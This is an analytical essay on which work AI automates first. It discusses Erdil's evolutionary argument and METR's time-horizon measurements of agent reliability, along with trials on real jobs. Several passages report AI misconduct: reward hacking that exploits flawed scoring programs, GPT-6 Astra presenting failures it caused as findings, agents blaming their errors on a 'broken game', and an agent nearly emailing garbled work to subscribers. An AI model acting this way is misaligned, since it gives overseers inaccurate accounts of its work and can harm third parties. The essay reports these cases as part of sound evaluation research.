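Nobody can observe past selection directly, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people vary in a skill. Heavy selection leaves little variation, and people then judge the skill easy because nobody around them is much better at it. In his blog post *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), the robotics researcher Eric Jang shows how much people overlook. He filmed himself opening a package of dates and counted about 14 motor and cognitive skills in 36 seconds of video, none of which he had noticed at the time.

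Erdil uses chess as an example of a skill that evolution never optimized. A middling club player might be rated 1200, and a world champion around 2800. Taking computers from the lower rating to the higher one required about 100,000 times more effective computing, counting both faster hardware and better software. Human brains don't differ by anywhere near that much in size or energy use. Erdil infers that chance differences in genes, upbringing or culture can make one person vastly better at chess than another because there was never selection pressure to narrow the gap. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point, calling people in general bad at chess and the champion Magnus Carlsen merely much better than most of them.

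For jobs, Erdil's rule is that machines should take over a task earlier when the gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, is wider. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) turns this rule into a measurement by combining variation in performance, its proxy for evolutionary optimization, with estimates of data abundance, tacit knowledge and how efficiently people learn compared with machines.

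Athletes seem to contradict the rule, because hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast however long they trained. One reply is that gymnastics and basketball are recent inventions, whereas walking and running are old. The best marathon runners take about two hours, and someone who walks the whole way takes about nine, or 4.5 times as long. The gap is wider in chess, where a weak player given 4.5 times as long to think as the champion would still lose.

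But the two gaps are in different units. The chess gap is the extra computing a machine needs, and the marathon gap is a ratio of times. Nobody has measured how much more computing a robot would need to run like a champion than like a jogger. The rule is also hard to apply to these jobs. Surgeons' skills may look similar partly because medical schools and hospitals turn away people with unsteady hands. Erdil calls variation one signal among many, which seems about right.

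### Training data as a rival explanation

Finally, Erdil argues that machines can make up for worse algorithms by training on far more examples than a person ever sees, so he expects automation to come late where such examples are scarce.

Sight is as old and as valuable as movement. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. They had not yet begun running these ideas on graphics chips. Moravec could not have known from the age of sight that much of the solution already existed.

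Erdil can reply that vision still came late. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at drawing a box around each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. However, machines learned to recognize objects before they could converse fluently, which they managed only in the 2020s, even though language evolved much later than sight. A defender of the argument might say that recognizing objects is only part of seeing, and Besiroglu still listed a full, humanlike grasp of images among the missing abilities in 2025. The simpler explanation for why object recognition came before conversation is that the web held a huge number of photographs.

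The age of a skill and the supply of data can therefore point in different directions:

| | Plenty of training data | Little training data |
|---|---|---|
| Old skill | Recognizing objects in photographs | Handling unfamiliar objects |
| New skill | Programming | Running a large company |

Evolution and the availability of data both suggest that programming will be automated early and handling objects late, since recordings of hands at work are scarce. These two examples therefore can't show which explanation matters more. Object recognition can help separate them, and data seems to have mattered more there. If that holds generally, dexterity could improve quickly once somebody collects enough robot data, even though it is an old skill.

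Narayanan offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on how the human brain evolved. In this view, machines learn fastest where they can check their own work. Chess programs improve by playing millions of games and finding out immediately who won. A program could write millions of legal arguments, but nobody could tell it quickly and accurately which ones were good.

The disagreement between Erdil and Narayanan matters most for judgment, such as that needed to manage a large organization. Erdil's rule implies that AI will learn this skill early, because it is new in evolutionary terms and good executives are far better at it than poor ones. Narayanan's explanation implies that AI will learn it late, because the feedback is slow and ambiguous. Erdil partly allows for this by noting that data on management is scarce. If AI systems master programming but still run companies badly, that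 will be evidence against a skill's evolutionary age being the main influence on when it is automated.

### Whether agency is old or new

The evolutionary argument implies that dexterity is hard to automate, because dexterity evolved long ago and is vital to survival. What it implies about agency depends on whether animals have agency too, which Patel discussed at length in his interview with Erdil and Besiroglu.

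Patel observed that no animal can book a flight either. He argued that people differ from other animals because they can make a long plan and carry it out. A person can learn to live in savanna, desert or tundra, while other animals rely on instinct or on surroundings that evolution has prepared them for. That would make long-range planning a recent skill, so by Erdil's own reasoning AI should acquire it soon.

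Erdil replied that animals already have many of the abilities a good worker needs, including sophisticated movement and the pursuit of long-term goals. An AI with the abilities of animals might already have human-level intelligence. People added culture, which lets them learn from others through language and imitation, and this is far more efficient than learning only from their own experience.

Patel agreed that a lion stalking a gazelle is doing something complicated, but he objected that evolution had supplied the goal and that a lion in the Sahara could not simply switch to hunting lizards. Erdil replied again that the genome is too small to hold detailed plans for hunting. He also thought a person with no useful knowledge of the Sahara would do only slightly better than the lion.

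An example Patel gave in a later interview, *Richard Sutton* (2025), supports Erdil on this point. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has studied how skills such as Arctic seal hunting pass between generations. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat safely. No individual could work all of this out alone, and people learn it by watching their elders. Their long plans come largely from culture, which may help explain why a human newcomer would struggle in the Sahara.

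But the example also supports Patel's conclusion. Much of human culture is now written down, and language models have been trained on a great deal of it, so they start with many of the plans that took people generations to develop.

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, disagreed with Patel even more than Erdil had. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel partly agreed, saying that all mammals seemed to keep learning from experience and AI systems did not, although those systems could solve mathematical problems that almost no animal can.

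Some animals adapt less well. Moravec described a wasp that leaves a paralyzed caterpillar beside its burrow while it opens the entrance. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar a short distance, the wasp fetches it and repeats the motions of opening the burrow, although it is already open. If the experimenter keeps moving the caterpillar, this apparently continues until one of them is exhausted. One of Moravec's example robot programs had a similar fault and would knock at a closed door forever. He proposed adding a weak pain signal for each repetition, so that the robot could become bored.

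The wasp example suggests that the two sides were partly discussing different parts of agency. One part is making a plan, and the other is noticing that the plan has failed. Detailed plans for human work are recent and often written down. The ability to notice failure and adapt to it is probably much older, at least in mammals, and people rarely write down how they do it.

AI agents in early 2025 failed in a way that fits this division. Claude could explain how to get out of Mount Moon, a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, because the web is full of guides to the game, but it was stuck there for days when it played. Erdil told Barnett that language models playing games often attributed unexpected results to a broken game instead of their own mistakes, so they failed to detect that they had departed from the plan.

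Erdil and Barnett gave another reason to expect agency to be hard to automate. Almost everyone can carry out simple plans and adjust them when circumstances change, so employers rarely test for this ability, and people overlook it when they list what a job requires. By Erdil's rule, evolution has probably optimized a skill that nearly everyone has. The argument is weaker for long-range planning than for small everyday corrections, because people differ in how well they manage a year-long project.

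Even if agency evolved long ago, the example of vision suggests that data could make up for it. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that about a trillion words of recorded plans and their execution could easily turn the models of 2025 into capable agents. But nobody had such records or knew what they would cost to produce. Barnett suggested recording people at work and then letting models practice by reinforcement learning.

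Erdil said he was relying on the argument from evolution because he saw no clear trend in agency to extrapolate. He would reconsider if models improved rapidly on a test he trusted or became competent at games they had never seen. Patel could already cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, but Erdil objected that the tasks were too neat. Good measurements of agency would still be better evidence than the argument from evolution.

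### Erdil's predicted order and the record so far

Erdil's ranking, which put mathematics, software and writing ahead of repair work and surgery, is almost two years old, and its broad order has held. *NeuroAI and Beyond* describes rapid progress in mathematics, language and scientific prediction, while the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner that regularly needs human help. Newman wrote in September, in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), that virtually all visible progress was in work that can happen inside a computer. No robot is as widely available as ChatGPT, and people outside the laboratories mostly see demonstration videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

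This only mildly supports the evolutionary argument. Chatbots were already writing code in December 2024, so anyone who extended existing trends would have predicted that programming would be automated before plumbing, without thinking about natural selection. Progress can also fall short of automation. As late as November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were still forecasting when AI would outperform the best human researchers. Erdil's prediction about management is hard to score because it did not involve replacing managers.

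Jobs that combine many kinds of tasks make a better test, and Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) covers many of them. Its index rates how well robots can currently do the physical tasks in US jobs. Robots can do three-quarters of those tasks, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs score high. General repair scores low because robots can do little of the work even under tightly controlled conditions, which matches what Erdil expected for mechanics and plumbers.

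Driving fits the argument less well because it relies heavily on perception, which Erdil also counted as an obstacle. The difference between driving and repair suggests that perception has become the easier part and that handling objects is the remaining obstacle.

Anthropic also found that much of the work that neither robots nor language models can yet do is highly interpersonal. Nursing, which robots can do little of, is both interpersonal and physical. Erdil's list left out interpersonal difficulty, even for teachers. He could have predicted it from the evolutionary argument, since reading other people's moods and motives is probably an old skill too.

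Physical work looks much further from full automation in the cost figures than in the ability figures. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on just 0.3% of job tasks. If their prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The price of a robot is a separate obstacle from the difficulty of learning to use its hands, and Erdil's argument does not cover it.

Robots' abilities have also grown slowly. Each year they have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't do. At that rate, the remainder would take about 34 years to halve, barring a breakthrough like the one in computer vision.

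## Long-horizon agency and how it is measured

Progress on long digital tasks looks much faster than progress in robotics, at least as measured by the time horizon, which forecasters often cite. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when the longest horizons were doubling about every seven months. By November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months. Whether this is progress in agency depends on what the tasks demand.

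### Agency apart from knowledge, memory and reasoning

Erdil and Barnett discussed how Claude spent days stuck in Mount Moon and how Operator got caught in loops. These look like failures of agency rather than knowledge, because the models could probably have explained the way out. Erdil observed that people used to say "common sense" when they meant knowledge about the world, and that by this standard models have more of it than most people. Barnett suspected that Operator sometimes failed to reach the next page of a website only because the button was not labeled "next."

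These cases test perception as well as long-horizon agency, because a player has to read the screen. An agent that mistook a wall for a doorway would wander in much the same way as one that never checked its plan.

Agency also differs from the ability to take in a lot of material. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, neither solving 1,000 one-hour math problems nor searching ten million words for one fact counts as a 1,000-hour task. An employer could split either job among many people working independently. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An agent needs memory for this, but a record of past attempts helps only if the agent uses it to try something else.

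Long-horizon agency is also distinct from reasoning. A problem in a programming contest is fully stated, and the contestant soon learns whether the answer is right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, compared failed runs by an older version of GPT-4 with failed runs by another model. Models had become much better at the parts of tasks that require logic, and much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating a failed action. They still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves.

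A time horizon measures these other abilities as well as agency. METR notes that agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A job that takes an engineer eight hours of trial and error may therefore require much less planning and correction from an agent that already knows most of the answer. Some of the growth in horizons probably comes from this extra knowledge.

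### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An easy task might be to write a single function, and a harder one to train a model that sorts data into categories. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, then attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Because these people have no background in the particular project, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need far less time.

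Next, METR connects a model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each task. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the decline:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, t is the human time, and the logarithm on the left is natural. METR chooses the α and β that best fit each agent's results. If β is 0.69, the odds halve each time the task length doubles.

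Suppose an agent with that β has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, meaning it has even odds of completing a 16-hour task. Its odds are 2 to 1, or 67%, on an eight-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a four-hour task. Its 50% horizon is therefore four times its 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, came close to this ratio, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

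A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. The agent might finish such a task in three or four hours. The horizon also does not carry over to other work, since METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### From seven months to under four

The original study tested models dating back to 2019 on 170 tasks. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days on average and the 80% horizon every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the doubling time.

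In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including more than twice as many that take people eight hours or longer as the previous version had. The long-run trend did not change, partly because METR could not retest the oldest models and reused their earlier scores. The new version showed faster growth for recent models.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
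|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of that acceleration came from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which steepened the trend.

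Within weeks, models had become too capable for the suite. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if they could still be measured. Agents had by then written a C compiler and ported a large computer game, projects that would take a person weeks or months. However, those projects had more exact specifications than most of METR's tasks.

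*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) gives METR's latest figure for the doubling time, about 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when they doubled every seven months. But 110 days lies between the January figures for models released since 2023 and since 2024, so it is not by itself evidence that progress sped up during 2026.

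The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also adds more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on these where they required judgment. This partly addresses Erdil's complaint that METR's tasks were too neat to measure agency.

### From even odds to dependable work

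Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so the length of task an agent can do dependably matters more for automation than its 50% horizon. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way to calculate one from the other. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls the way a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

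p = 0.5^(t / h)

The 50% horizon is h, and task length is measured in human time. If h is 16 hours, the agent completes half of all 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and 71% of eight-hour tasks. The longest task it can complete with probability p is h multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). For 80% this factor is 0.32, which gives about five hours. For 99% it is 0.0145, which gives 14 minutes.

The formula also shows how long reliable performance should lag behind a 50% success rate. The last two columns below give the time from when an agent can do 16-hour tasks half the time to when one can do them at the higher rate, assuming horizons keep doubling at a steady pace.

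| Success rate | Longest task for an agent with a 16-hour horizon | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 66 months | 34 months |

On these assumptions, requiring 99% reliability rather than 50% now delays automation by a little under two years. That is short compared with the decades between Erdil's forecast and that of Lifland and colleagues.

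Ord saw the pattern as indirect evidence about agency. One would expect a constant failure rate if a long task were a chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. An agent that often noticed and repaired its errors would not fail so easily. So if the model is right, agents in early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes.

### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

By Ord's account, his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. It was better for some models and worse for others. But it predicts that an 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth. Agents were therefore less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies. If METR's curve with those ratios held up to 99% reliability, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would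 succeed 99% of the time only on tasks no longer than about three to ten minutes, depending on the ratio. Nobody has checked this directly. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

People's success rates fell more slowly than the constant-rate model predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would leave them at 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their earlier mistakes, which would be a real difference in agency. Ord also suggested that the slower decline could instead come from combining strong and weak workers in the figures, with the strong ones accounting for most of the success on long tasks.

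The same complication affects the agents' curves, because tasks also differ. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk, average success is about 75% on one-hour tasks and 45% on ten-hour tasks. Agents fail most of the hard tasks early, so the failure rate seems to drop as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task.

Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant, and now holds that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Zhao replies that no curve of success against task length can establish this, however precise the data, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

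Zhao's alternative is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. This holds even when some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

In METR's data, pairs of runs both succeeded more often than that. For the five frontier models in the original data, Zhao's intervals rule out a constant or falling failure rate, given the assumptions of the method. In the Time Horizon 1.1 data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who measured the task length at which four runs in a row succeed half the time. That length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

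This could mean that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. It could also mean that the time a task takes a person is only a loose guide to how hard it is for an AI, so that an agent tends to manage a given task either every time or never. METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, suggest that the second explanation is important. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third and failed in all six on another third. If each run had a 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only 3% of the time.

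The pattern extends well beyond GPT-5. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when an AI attempted a task several times, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases. That share would be about 60% if METR's curve were right and the runs were independent.

An employer that has watched an agent do the same kind of job many times can assign it the jobs it always completes, and for those the 14-minute limit is probably much too pessimistic. But rerunning a failed job helps less than it would if failures were random, because the agent fails some jobs every time.

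Zhao suggests settling the matter by giving agents the same task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes close to this, using 10,664 runs on generated tasks that the experimenters could lengthen. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a constant proportion with each added step, as Ord's original model predicts. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed abruptly. The kind of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model. A constant failure rate therefore seems a decent approximation for many tasks when their content is held fixed, though the generated tasks are simpler than most jobs.

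### How far to trust the numbers

The largest weakness of these measurements in 2026 was a shortage of hard tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so METR had few tasks hard enough to find the model's limit. METR's 95% interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The lengths of most of the longest tasks were also estimates, because METR had human completion times for only five of the 31.

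Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work, can also distort the results. For example, a model might exploit a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review each suspicious run before deciding how to score it. When it built Time Horizon 1.1, METR also changed or dropped some tasks that were easy to cheat on. These decisions matter most on the longest tasks, where rescoring a few runs can change the estimate a lot.

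As the suite ran short of difficult tasks, choices in the analysis began to matter more. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR reported correcting a mistake in regularization, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

The 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks because METR does not estimate it separately. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026) explains that only two numbers determine the whole curve. If a new model starts solving a few very hard tasks, the fitted curve flattens and can cross the 80% line at a shorter task length, so the improvement could make the model appear less dependable. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) let each task have its own difficulty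 apart from its length, which changed 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether the time a task takes humans measures difficulty evenly. METR's formula assumes a straight line, in which each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

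This mostly changes the curve for the GPT-4 era, when horizons passed through the flat stretch. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly match. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they scored each AI's overall ability without converting it into human time, the scores rose almost exactly along METR's line. But they warn that difficulty may not keep rising evenly for tasks longer than a day. Another flat stretch would make horizons leap without much improvement in the models, while a steep one would make progress appear to stall.

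Human times are also uncertain because METR times only a few people on each task. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

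The doubling time is more reliable because it depends only on ratios. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical engineers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Even a 2.3-fold error amounts to only about four months of progress at the November pace. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. Those tasks would then look shorter than they really are, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

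Extrapolating the trend is riskier than measuring it. In March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted the record far better than straight-line growth or growth that speeds up toward infinity. Using the newer data, Moss found four reasonable trend shapes that fit about equally well but lead to widely different forecasts. A forecast of month-long horizons by a certain date therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve that the data do not settle.

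### Whether very long projects need a separate skill

Besiroglu's list of abilities that AI might still lack included coherence over very long tasks. Cotra doubts that there are many such tasks. Two people cannot usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on all the earlier ones. A day's work is somewhat easier to divide. A month-long software project divides fairly well and may even benefit from a written plan, and companies nearly always break up projects that take years of labor. A large project is in this way like an arithmetic test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred 30-second tasks.

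If that were completely true, agents that could dependably do 80 hours of work might keep a project of any size moving. Some would divide up the work and others would do the pieces, with records good enough that no single agent had to remember the whole project. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a team benefit from understanding the larger purpose in ways a task list can't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring tasks by how long a large team would need, since work that a team can't speed up is closer to being intrinsically long.

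Dividing a project does not remove the reliability problem. If a 160-hour project becomes ten pieces of 16 hours, and agents complete each piece half the time, the chance that all ten succeed is about one in a thousand. With 99% success on each piece, the chance is about 90%. Between those extremes, the outcome depends on whether the agents or their supervisors can detect a failed piece before the agents build on it.

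## From benchmark tasks to real digital work

Somebody has to notice that part of a project has failed before anyone can repair it. A program checks for failure in METR's tasks, but few jobs come with such a program or with complete written instructions. People who doubt that benchmark progress carries over to jobs mostly point to this difference, and by late 2026 they could cite several trials on real work. AI companies had their own figures, some of which supported the opposite view.

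### What a job adds to a task

OpenAI worked with hundreds of experts to build GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Its model GPT-5.2 soon matched industry professionals on it, yet AI's effect on the economy remained small. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho attributes this gap to benchmark developers choosing tidy tasks with clear answers so that the tests can run quickly and automatically. Ho ran a less rigorous test in February 2026. He gave AI agents three tasks from his own job and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, but all three attempts failed.

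| Ho's task | What the agent produced | When Ho expected even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a website that runs a complex economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied survey data | A readable draft with so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article onto two websites | The main text on one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

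An agent usually lacks the context that an employee picks up over months. Claude Opus 4.5, which drafted the article, had little information about Ho's preferences as a writer. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds, which fixed some problems and introduced others. Programmers rely on unwritten knowledge too. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), agents attempted ten tasks from companies' private code and had to follow local conventions on matters such as billing and tax. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. That figure may not hold for other companies, since the test had only ten tasks.

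Goals are also vaguer at work than in benchmarks. An employer who wants a clear chart may not be able to say in advance what would make it clear, so the agent has to infer this from earlier charts.

Working with other people makes the job harder still. Ho gives the example of a podcast interview. AI might soon write better questions than Epoch AI's staff do, but the host also has to follow the guest's answers and ask what listeners would want to know next. ORGWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine-hour workdays, tests a little of this by requiring agents to handle changing responsibilities and obey an organization's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The results vary so widely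 that the average model is a poor guide to what the leading ones can do.

Feedback can also be slow. A programmer learns within minutes whether a program passes its tests, but a scientist who chooses a poor research direction may not find out for a year.

Some errors also have serious consequences. While ChatGPT's agent was copying Ho's article, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post, with its garbled footnotes, to more than 10,000 subscribers. The post wasn't sent, and Ho stepped in. On a benchmark, this would have counted as an ordinary failure, but an employer who had watched it might insist on supervising even an agent that nearly always succeeded.

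Ho's third task partly tested perception. Copying the article takes Ho about two hours of tedious clicking, and the agents struggled largely because they misread the screen. Claude complained that a menu had not opened when Ho could see that it had. Ho notes that METR's horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, although they were growing at about the same rate.

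### Trials on Epoch AI's own work

In October, Epoch AI extended Ho's experiment to six models and 11 tasks. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other, so a score of 100% would mean they could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

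GPT-6 Astra made an error especially relevant to agency when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models. In 2025, Erdil described a similar habit in models that played games and blamed their own mistakes on the game being broken. Fable 5.1's worst error was more a matter of judgment. Despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style, it designed a cluttered graphic, while a human designer drew a simple chart. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

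The result was the same with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two and four others in November. None met the employee standard, including the two top scorers on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

The choice of tasks biases the trial, however. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. If the testers keep removing tasks that machines can do, the remaining ones will always seem too hard for machines. Epoch AI is also a single small employer, and its researchers probably do more open-ended work than most people with desk jobs.

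A machine that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it fails may be the hardest. But agents could also start producing acceptable work quite suddenly. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently. It will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. If its chance on each requirement rises to 95%, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time.

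This may help explain the very low early scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cites a best score of 2.5% and a score of 1.7% for GPT-5. In about 46% of the failures, the work was below professional standard, and in another 36% it was incomplete or malformed. These scores date from the GPT-5 generation, so they provide a baseline for the agents of late 2026 but don't show how well those agents perform.

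### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how well agents do work that its researchers wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that in October agents working without help completed 46% of these tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

These percentages give a rough growth rate. The odds of success rose about 2.85-fold, from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds halve each time a task doubles in length, as in the earlier example of METR's curve, then the 50% horizon grew by the same factor, doubling about every four and a half months. That is not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, and the work was far less tidy. The estimate assumes that researchers gave agents similar tasks in both months, but they may instead have learned which jobs to delegate.

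Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents managed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Engineers can test inference code too, so agents don't always do well where a program can check the answer. Such code also has to fit into a large private system, so missing context may be a bigger obstacle here than vague goals.

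eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over a six-month period required at least one human intervention. It also warns against treating hours of agent work as a measure of scientific output. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power by then.

The agents were also expensive, which would matter even if they succeeded every time. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the figure for the top users at $23,000.

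### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that figures like OpenAI's contradict the benchmark trend. He compares the horizons that benchmarks lead people to expect with those observed inside two companies. At 80% success, the expected horizon is 33 times the observed one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

Naam estimates the expected horizon by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizon METR would probably measure for that model. The observed horizon is the length of real research task at which a company's agents succeed 80% of the time, based on OpenAI's report and the document Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The larger number in each ratio is therefore an extrapolation from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement.

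Naam's other ratios use the horizon expected of the strongest models on September 1, which was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's observed horizon and 177 times Google's, so the observed horizons must have been about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. A ratio of 33 then corresponds to an expected horizon of between six and seven hours. The smaller ratios are fairer because they compare each company's results with the model its own staff were using. The original *AI 2027* scenario did worse on this test, with ratios of 111 and 114.

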